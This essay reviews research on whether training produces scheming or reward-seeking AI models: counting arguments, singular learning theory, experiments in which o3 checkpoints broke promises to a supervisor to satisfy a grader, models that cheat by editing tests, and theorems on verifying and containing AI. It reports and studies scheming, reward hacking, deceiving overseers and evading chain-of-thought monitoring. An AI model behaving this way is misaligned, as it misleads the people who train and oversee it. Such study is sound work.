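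These rates measure how often models hack, not how much true reward is lost. To measure the loss, researchers need to track the proxy and the true reward separately. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this, and counts behavior as hacking only if the proxy rises and the true reward falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a large model that fails this way learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective, and the failure rarely looks like a total collapse. Marklund and colleagues likewise describe most published examples as benign. When OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 exploited flaws in a chess environment in 2025, for example, the result was a fraudulent win.

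Small losses so far are good evidence about current systems under current amounts of optimization, but weaker evidence about what would happen under stronger optimization. On the video platform, measurements up to a revenue of 5 would show only improvement. The true reward can also fall abruptly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which it rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

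## Counting arguments for scheming and the mathematics of simplicity

Even a flawless training objective might produce a model with the wrong goals, because a model can earn high reward as a means to something else. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the version that worries him most, *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later for itself or other AI systems. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and care about something beyond the current training episode. It would also behave well on tests of its motives, which makes it hard to detect. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its situation.

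### The count

Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. A model that isn't scheming will earn high reward only if it wants something closely tied to collecting coins, such as the coins or the reward itself. A schemer could earn high reward while wanting almost anything that extends beyond the episode, such as to maximize paperclips or staples over all time, because performing well now may help it pursue that goal later. Far more goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than without it. According to the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

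The counting argument assumes that a model can protect its goals from training by performing well. If training keeps changing those goals anyway, fewer possible goals will give a model a reason to scheme.

Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the strict argument, because it treats every high-reward model as equally likely. By analogy, someone whose town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Carlsmith also considers a case with 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. But training can overcome the ratio only if something in it favors models that don't scheme, such as pressure against the extra reasoning a schemer does.

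Carlsmith is swayed instead by what he calls the "hazy" argument, though he describes it as "unprincipled and informal". On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it.

### Networks that should never generalize

Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. A network that memorizes its training examples can do anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific. There are therefore many more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the strict counting argument, training should almost always produce a network that memorizes.

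One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Among all the functions that get the 992 training problems right, only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 gets at least half of the others right. The network still generalized, even though networks can represent functions that generalize badly. Goldstein and colleagues created "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, while ordinary training found a network with 98.5% accuracy.

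Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random, 1/2 if its position along a random radius is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is random. The question has no answer until someone specifies a procedure for picking the chord, and the corresponding procedure for AI systems is training.

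This is a good reason to reject the strict argument, but it isn't evidence that schemers are rare. Success on new test data counts against memorizers, but a competent schemer would also do well on that data. Belrose and Pope nonetheless put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also argue that training is biased against scheming, partly because they think deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. That argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

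### Counting parameter settings instead

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who has defended counting arguments for scheming, agrees that counting functions is invalid. Hubinger says his own arguments were always about parameter settings.

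Suppose a network's parameters consist of 100 bits. If a simple rule fixes 40 of them, the other 60 can take any value, so 2^60 settings implement the rule. Suppose there are also 2^25 memorizing functions (about 34 million), each of which fixes 70 bits and so has 2^30 settings. Together they have 2^55 settings, so the simple rule has 32 times as many as all of them combined. If each memorizing function fixed only 60 bits, together they would have 2^65 settings, 32 times as many as the rule.

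Counting parameter settings can therefore predict that networks generalize, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it also predicts scheming. Turner says a repaired argument would need to establish roughly how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and now describes the permutation counts in the power-seeking theorems as irrelevant counting arguments too. Turner's criticism doesn't cover models that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, an important exception because many coding agents are now trained this way.

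A related argument is that training favors simple solutions, and a schemer's goal can be as simple as possible. Carlsmith estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so doing without one would save a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty if it has to convince its trainers that it is honest. It can save only by aiming at a simpler concept that it also has, and aiming at honesty instead may take almost no extra parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning required for scheming outweighs the saving from a simpler goal.

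### A measure over trained models

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the relevant volumes directly. They were testing the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, apart from the loss, the kind of network training finds depends mainly on how much of parameter space each kind occupies. They estimated that the probability of randomly drawn initial parameters matching the behavior of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. A poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they have not tested this.

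*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, provides theorems about such volumes. It describes a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior probability distribution over parameter settings. After n examples, the learner multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a new distribution, called the *posterior*.

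Near a given solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within c of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like c^λ as c approaches zero. The exponent λ (lambda) is the *local learning coefficient*. Suppose moving a single parameter a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w². The loss then stays within 0.0001 of its minimum for any w between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, that range is ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4. Solutions with a lower λ require less precise parameters, and in this theory they count as simpler.

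The main formula has an intuitive explanation. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n get almost no weight in the posterior. The remaining settings near the solution have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying the two gives e^(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

F = n L + λ ln n

The solution with the lower free energy gets more posterior probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.098 and a λ of 200.

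| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, accurate solution | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 2,822 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 12,103 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 100,763 | Simple |
| 1,100,000 | 110,696 | 110,582 | Accurate |
| 2,000,000 | 200,725 | 198,902 | Accurate |

The two are equal when n/ln n = 150/0.002 = 75,000, at about 1.04 million examples. The odds switch abruptly, from about 10^31 to 1 in favor of the simple solution after a million examples to about 10^49 to 1 against it after 1.1 million. These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n. The choice of prior can also delay the switch or prevent it.

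### What the formula implies about scheming

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. Even if the training data specify the intended behavior perfectly, the posterior can favor the misaligned solution when n is small. The mathematics is sound, but the paper assumes that the misaligned solution is simpler.

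More data would eventually correct that problem, but it might not correct scheming. If a schemer and an aligned model have the same training loss, the nL terms cancel and only λ matters. Wang and Murfet (2026) likewise say in *Patterning* that λ determines which solution the posterior favors among those with equal loss. If the schemer's λ is lower by just 1, the odds in its favor are about a million to one after a million examples, and they keep growing with more data of the same kind. If the aligned model's λ is lower by 1 instead, the same odds favor the aligned model.

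The number of possible goals still matters, but a small difference in λ can outweigh it. If there are 2^100 separate scheming solutions with the same λ, their combined free energy is ln(2^100), or about 69, lower than that of a single one. After a million examples, an aligned solution could make up for this with a λ only about 5 lower.

A small difference in performance can also determine which model the posterior favors. Suppose a schemer's λ is lower than an aligned model's by 1, but its extra reasoning raises its loss by 0.0001. The posterior then favors the aligned model after about 117,000 examples. Carlsmith's question about how much a schemer's extra reasoning hurts its performance is therefore as important as the number of goals it could have.

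### The extension to reinforcement learning

These results concern learning from examples, but people who worry about scheming mostly have agents in mind. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, January 2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss L with a policy's expected regret per episode. The data are n recorded episodes, which may come from earlier versions of the policy, with a correction for the difference. The paper proves that the posterior over policies concentrates according to the same trade-off.

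The theorem assumes that no possible episode does better than the best expected return from its starting point. This is true if actions have fully predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in games of chance, where a lucky player can beat the best expected return. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the formula holds only under a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which someone has to check in each case. A simple policy that earns less than the intended one is at best locally optimal, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the comparison between the two, which is the one that matters most for misalignment.

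Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's predictions with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training typically went through three phases:

- The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
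- It went straight to the cheese.

Regret dropped sharply at each transition while the estimated λ jumped, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Across 25 runs, the average λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Training moved from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, as the theory predicts, though the evidence comes from a single small environment.

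If a developer stopped training in the second phase, the agent would run to the corner and often miss the cheese, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Elliott and colleagues suggest that power-seeking could arise in a similar way, because acquiring resources in every environment may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each. They have not measured λ for any power-seeking policy of this kind.

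λ also can't be read off from behavior. In a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), the same team found that the network kept getting simpler late in training, although its policy was nearly fixed. Two agents that act alike can therefore have different values of λ.

### From the posterior to real training

Companies train models with stochastic gradient descent rather than by computing a posterior. The algorithm starts from one random setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss on a small batch of data. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two methods an open challenge. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the region's volume, but say that this needs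 more research. Nobody knows how to convert n into training steps, so the switch at a million examples doesn't correspond to any particular point in a real training run.

Nobody has computed λ for a scheming solution and an aligned one. Doing so would require a network of each kind, and a schemer trained on purpose might have a different λ from one that arose by accident.

People who worry about scheming can fairly claim that good performance in training doesn't rule it out, and that more data of the same kind might not help. But they can't calculate the probability of scheming from the number of possible goals without knowing how much weight training gives to each. The same limit applies to counting arguments against the danger, such as Bengio and colleagues' claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

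Skeptics can fairly claim that counting alone establishes nothing and that training strongly favors some solutions over others, but it doesn't follow that training disfavors schemers. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of scheming, 25%, is 250 times Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, and the theorems are compatible with both.

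## Does reinforcement learning produce models that seek reward?

A schemer has to keep track of what its training rewards, because it earns high reward only as a means to a later goal. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on how training selects for patterns of reasoning, therefore treats *reward-seeking* as a necessary condition for this kind of deception. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Reward-seeking is easier to test for than scheming. During 2026, research on it moved from informal argument to toy models and then to experiments on one of OpenAI's models.

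### The argument and Turner's objection

The informal argument is that reinforcement learning adjusts a model until it earns high reward, so a capable model will end up seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call the automated process that scores a model's outputs the *grader*. Working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function, so they expect more training to push models towards doing this.

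Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, had objected to the simple version in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not involve reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI with a rule that makes it grab trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view. Training could strengthen this rule until the AI collected every piece of trash and earned the maximum reward, without ever representing reward.

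An AI with only the trash rule is indistinguishable from a reward-seeker until someone leaves the AI's reward counter within its reach. The AI with only the trash rule would then ignore the counter, while a reward-seeker might tamper with it.

Turner's objection shows that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. *Physics of RL* accepts that a model could in principle memorize a good action for every training situation, but it also cites reward-seeking reasoning that emerged unintentionally in real training runs. The remaining question is when training favors models that memorize good actions and when it favors models that seek reward.

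### What convergence theorems leave open

Some convergence theorems prove that training reaches the highest possible reward. They describe what a model does at the end of training, but several motives can produce the same behavior, so the theorems don't show whether the model seeks reward.

The research group Geodesic gives the example of a model that chooses between three ways of thinking about a task. One usually fails. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often in training but behave differently in new situations. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is called the gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues proved in 2026 that in this setting, idealized training, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, always converges to the highest reward.

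The same training also magnifies any initial difference in probability between the two successful motives. The update to each option is proportional to its *advantage* (how much better than average its reward is) multiplied by its current probability. The aligned and misaligned motives have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update. Geodesic proves that the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing throughout training.

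Suppose the ineffective option always fails, the other two always succeed, and the model starts out with the aligned motive in 6% of attempts and the misaligned one in 4%. By the time failures have fallen from 90% to 1%, the aligned motive accounts for 91.5% of attempts and the misaligned one for 7.5%. Swapping the starting shares swaps the final ones. The success rate follows the same curve in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell which motive had become dominant.

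Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so the estimate is noisy. In Geodesic's simulations, this noise sent runs with identical starting points towards different winners. These toy models prove only that convergence to the highest reward doesn't determine the motive. Geodesic adds that they are not proof that language models will behave this way.

When one option earns more reward than the other, the model's starting point matters less. If honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1, a model that rarely cheats at first may initially learn the honest solution, but enough further training will still lead it to cheat.

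Reward can also leave the wording of a model's reasoning undetermined. Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before answering, and developers read it for signs of bad motives. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Koller proved that RLVR permits the language of the reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary usage, whereas training on worked examples does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose on new reasoning tasks, where the original model lacked the behavior that training was meant to produce. Koller also proved that any constraint on the drift also constrains the expected reward. The proof that RLVR permits drift does not show that it causes drift, but it is a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone to identify a model's motives.

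### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL* proposes conditions under which training would favor reward-seeking. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on "local" methods specific to the task. Four kinds of quantity then determine the outcome:

- The *propensity* p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given training environment.
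- The *skill* of each approach is the reward it earns on average.
- The *learnability* of a propensity or skill is how quickly it changes with training.
- *Transfer* is how much a change in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, following the gradient changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), at the rate

α · p(1 − p) · (skill with reward-seeking − skill without it)

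where α is the learnability of the propensity. If reward-seeking earns more, p rises, but slowly at first: p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%. Meanwhile the model practices its local methods in 99% of attempts. If they catch up before p has grown much, the difference in skill disappears and so does the pressure towards reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can win this race by starting with a large enough lead in skill, or by improving so fast that it overtakes the local methods.

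Adding training environments can favor reward-seeking because it transfers between tasks. Reasoning about a grader may be useful in a coding task, a mathematics task and a web-browsing task, so practice in each raises the propensity in all of them. A trick for one coding task may be useless elsewhere, in which case training on other tasks doesn't reinforce it. The *critical diversity* is the number of environments above which reward-seeking dominates at the end of training.

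A simplified calculation shows how the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win can depend on its starting propensity. Suppose local methods don't transfer and always take the same time to catch up, while every environment adds equally to the growth of reward-seeking. As long as p is small, the formula above makes 1/p fall by a fixed amount per environment before the gap in skill closes. If that amount is 5, a starting propensity of 1% (where 1/p is 100) requires 20 environments, and one of 0.1% requires 200. Plotting the number of environments against the starting propensity on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. *Physics of RL* also finds roughly straight lines in its fuller model, so enough variety can make reward-seeking win, however rare it is at the start.

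The essay's simulations vary the environments too. They represent each environment as a point in a space with 4 or 100 dimensions, make transfer between environments depend on how close their points are, and draw the starting skills and learnabilities at random. More variety still favored reward-seeking, provided reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the local methods.

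The opposite happened in CoinRun, where slightly varying the coin's position made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. Both results make sense because varied levels penalize "go right" but not "do whatever earns reward", which by definition succeeds on every level if the agent is competent enough. More variety may therefore remove crude substitute goals and favor the more general goal of earning reward.

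The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. These include the assumptions that each attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, that a single number represents the tendency to seek reward, and that the effects of different environments simply add together. Another is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the model's skill when it does think about reward. Relaxing this last assumption could make reward-seeking more likely to prevail, because reward-seeking attempts would benefit from everything the model learned without thinking about reward.

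Other changes to the toy model could work against reward-seeking. One reader of the essay wanted it to include a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking succeeds only by drawing on local skills, a model that already has those skills gains little by also learning to seek reward. Another reader suggested that narrower drives might make the best strategies for a task easier to notice and learn. The claim that variety promotes reward-seeking follows from the toy model, but the essay presents it as only a hypothesis about language models.

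### Measuring what training selects for

Testing the hypothesis requires a way to measure selection in real training. The basic arithmetic comes from evolutionary biology, where it is known as the Price equation. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by a weight w and rescales the results to add up to 1. Let z be 1 for attempts that show some trait and 0 for the rest. Then

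change in the trait's frequency = covariance of w and z / average of w

This is exact. For example, suppose 10% of attempts show the trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, the others earn 0.5, and the weights equal the rewards. The covariance is then 0.027 and the average weight is 0.53, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.027/0.53, or 5.1 percentage points, to 15.1%.

The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. If a model's more careful programs happened to use single quotation marks, those would spread too. The equation also can't predict a whole training run, because the covariance changes after every step. And a neural network can't adjust each attempt separately, because all attempts depend on the same parameters.

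Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for this problem, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on different reinforcement learning pipelines. Their goal is to replace qualitative arguments about what training favors with measurements that people on different sides can compare, and to find which pressures developers would need to change.

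Such measurements could test, for example, the toy model's link between variety and reward-seeking. The intuition is that if a million attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100,000 attempts in which to develop. With a thousand environments, it has only 1,000, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all million.

Reward-seeking is one such strategy, but so is trying to do what the user wants. As a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Variety may therefore favor general strategies over narrow ones without determining which general strategy the model learns. That depends on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and on which strategy is more common at the start of training.

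### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking directly. A model that seeks reward and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers put the two goals in conflict. They further trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model could not copy a behavior from them.

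An early version of the method, which described only one party's preferences, failed because a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style could infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final version therefore uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other learns the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones, which a wish to please the leadership can't explain.

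To check the method, the team trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party a version had been trained to please. It did worst on the version trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four tests.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The team made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Preferences changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better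 at absorbing the documents.

To test honesty, another experiment required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
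|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was honest when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and mostly dishonest when it had learned the opposite. A test that involved falsifying regulatory reports produced a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a shift of 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

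These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader can affect whether a model lies, and that this effect grew during one real training run. The tasks were short, and the results don't show how often the released o3 lies, because the checkpoints had no safety training and the documents changed them further. On the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

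Reading the model's written reasoning would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. The early and late checkpoints differed greatly in their sensitivity to the grader, but they mentioned graders about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Anthropic has reported internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

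### The attempt to find the effect in Olmo

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), reported on December 4, 2026 by a participant in an AI safety course, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. Its training was probably much smaller than o3's, and may have been less varied or offered fewer chances to benefit from thinking about the grader. A less capable model may also know too little about its own training to find that strategy.

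Alternatively, the method may have missed reward-seeking in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. Even after successful training, models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. The small effect in the Kimi model that had learned to cheat suggests that the method's sensitivity varies between models. A copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would be a useful control. If the method detected reward-seeking in that copy but not in the ordinary version, the null result would be much more convincing.

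The toy model could explain both results if o3's training exceeded the critical diversity and Olmo's did not. But nobody has measured the critical diversity for either model, so the toy model could accommodate almost any pair of results. *Physics of RL* argues that testing the model on existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult, because researchers could not study any single assumption carefully there. It instead proposes small experiments in which researchers control the skills and the starting propensity. If reward-seeking needed a smaller head start as they added environments, that would support the theory.

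### From seeking reward to causing harm

The proofs so far concern simplified learners, and the clearest measurement comes from one model's training run. Any link from these results to serious harm is still conjecture. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker would be least reliable where nobody checks its work, since it would have no grader to satisfy. Their experiment didn't test this, because it varied the grader's criteria but not whether a grader was present. It also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal, as a schemer would.

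Models could also do well in training because of motives other than seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives centered on performing well in training and evaluations, and says it is far from certain that any will arise. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehavior of current models, such as writing code that works only for the known tests, increasingly resembles what these motives would produce. It calls its analysis of how such motives could lead to human disempowerment "inherently speculative".

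It is also unknown whether training can remove the problem. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists two central questions about this, whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. In one existing technique, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable, so that exploiting it counts as following instructions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that this might instead strengthen reward-seeking and merely tie it to the environments where developers use the prompt.

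Removing information about graders from a model's training data could backfire too. Current models often follow automated graders literally but make more effort to understand what a human wants. Puria considers it possible, though not the most likely outcome, that a model that could no longer tell graders from people would treat people the way it treats graders.

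## Impossibility theorems: unverifiable safety and unavoidable errors

If training can leave a model with motives that nobody intended, developers would benefit from a tool that could inspect any AI system and determine whether it is safe. Computability theory rules out a tool that does this correctly for every system. That result doesn't imply that nobody can ever verify the safety of an advanced AI, though several papers draw that conclusion.

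### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. G would run forever if H outputs yes and stop if H outputs no. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong and can't exist.

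In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behavior, not on its text, and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it is safe, and suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe. Take any program P with an input w, and any unsafe program U, and combine them into a new program:

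1. Run P on w internally, with no effect on the outside world.
2. If P stops, do whatever U does.

If P never stops, the new program never reaches the second step, so it does nothing and is safe. If P stops, the new program behaves like U and is unsafe. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether P stops, which Turing proved no program can do for every P. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. If doing nothing counts as unsafe, as it might for a program that must answer emergency calls, the same proof works with a safe program in place of U.

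*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that is hard to classify. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but running the program for longer can never prove that none exists. A proof of the conjecture would show that the safe stays closed. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular program, because it only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

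### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs any given program on a given input and then executes an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans only if the given program stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and that its language includes an instruction that harms humans.

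The proof is correct, but it relies on a superintelligence's ability to run any program, not on its intelligence. An ordinary laptop has the same ability, if one ignores its limited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but add that computability theory can't answer that question. A machine that can run every program can also run predictable ones, so Turing's and Gödel's theorems don't establish the stronger conclusion that *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws from them, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

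Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine whenever it would harm humans and allows it to act in every other case. Keeping the machine switched off, or letting it run only programs that experts have proved harmless, would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because either strategy would also block some harmless programs. The theorem therefore rules out perfect control without false alarms. But *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

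Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to illustrate the difficulty. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols of any machine that has the same number of internal states and eventually stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the record holder from 1989 is a busy beaver. The five-state case could be solved even though the general problem is undecidable.

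### Programs in a checkable form

Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must give a correct answer for every program. A checker that can reject programs it can't verify is much easier to build. For example, it could approve a program only if a forbidden instruction appears nowhere in its text. If programs can't rewrite themselves, this checker never approves an unsafe one, but it rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction and never reach it. The Linux kernel applies the same principle to small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, and admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, even if the list omits some safe programs.

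People can also verify an individual program, even a complicated one. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires. The proof implies that every call to the kernel finishes. Rice's theorem applies to C programs in general, but the seL4 team needed a proof for only one program, which they had designed with verification in mind.

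Verifying seL4 took many person-years, and the proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler were correct. A language model is much harder to verify, because its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers and nobody has a formal specification of harmlessness. The seL4 proof shows that Rice's theorem does not make verification impossible, but it is not evidence that verifying a language model is feasible.

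Pérez-Acle also tested safety checks on simple programs. Methods that never guess could determine whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions, and they made no mistakes. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe.

These figures are less reassuring if an AI model writes programs to get past the checker. A program with a time limit of T steps can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers before the limit is wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program for all T steps. A gatekeeper can stay safe by refusing any program it can't settle quickly, but it then refuses useful programs too. In Pérez-Acle's toy models,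 the simplest checkable list covered 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Nobody has measured the corresponding loss for code written by AI agents.

### Machines built to halt

The proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that might never stop. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes AI systems that always stop. A neural network without loops does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. Someone could run it on all 2^L possible inputs of L bits and apply a *judge function*, which decides whether each output is acceptable. That makes it decidable whether every output is acceptable, but not practical to check. Checking every 100-bit input (about 12 characters of text) at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

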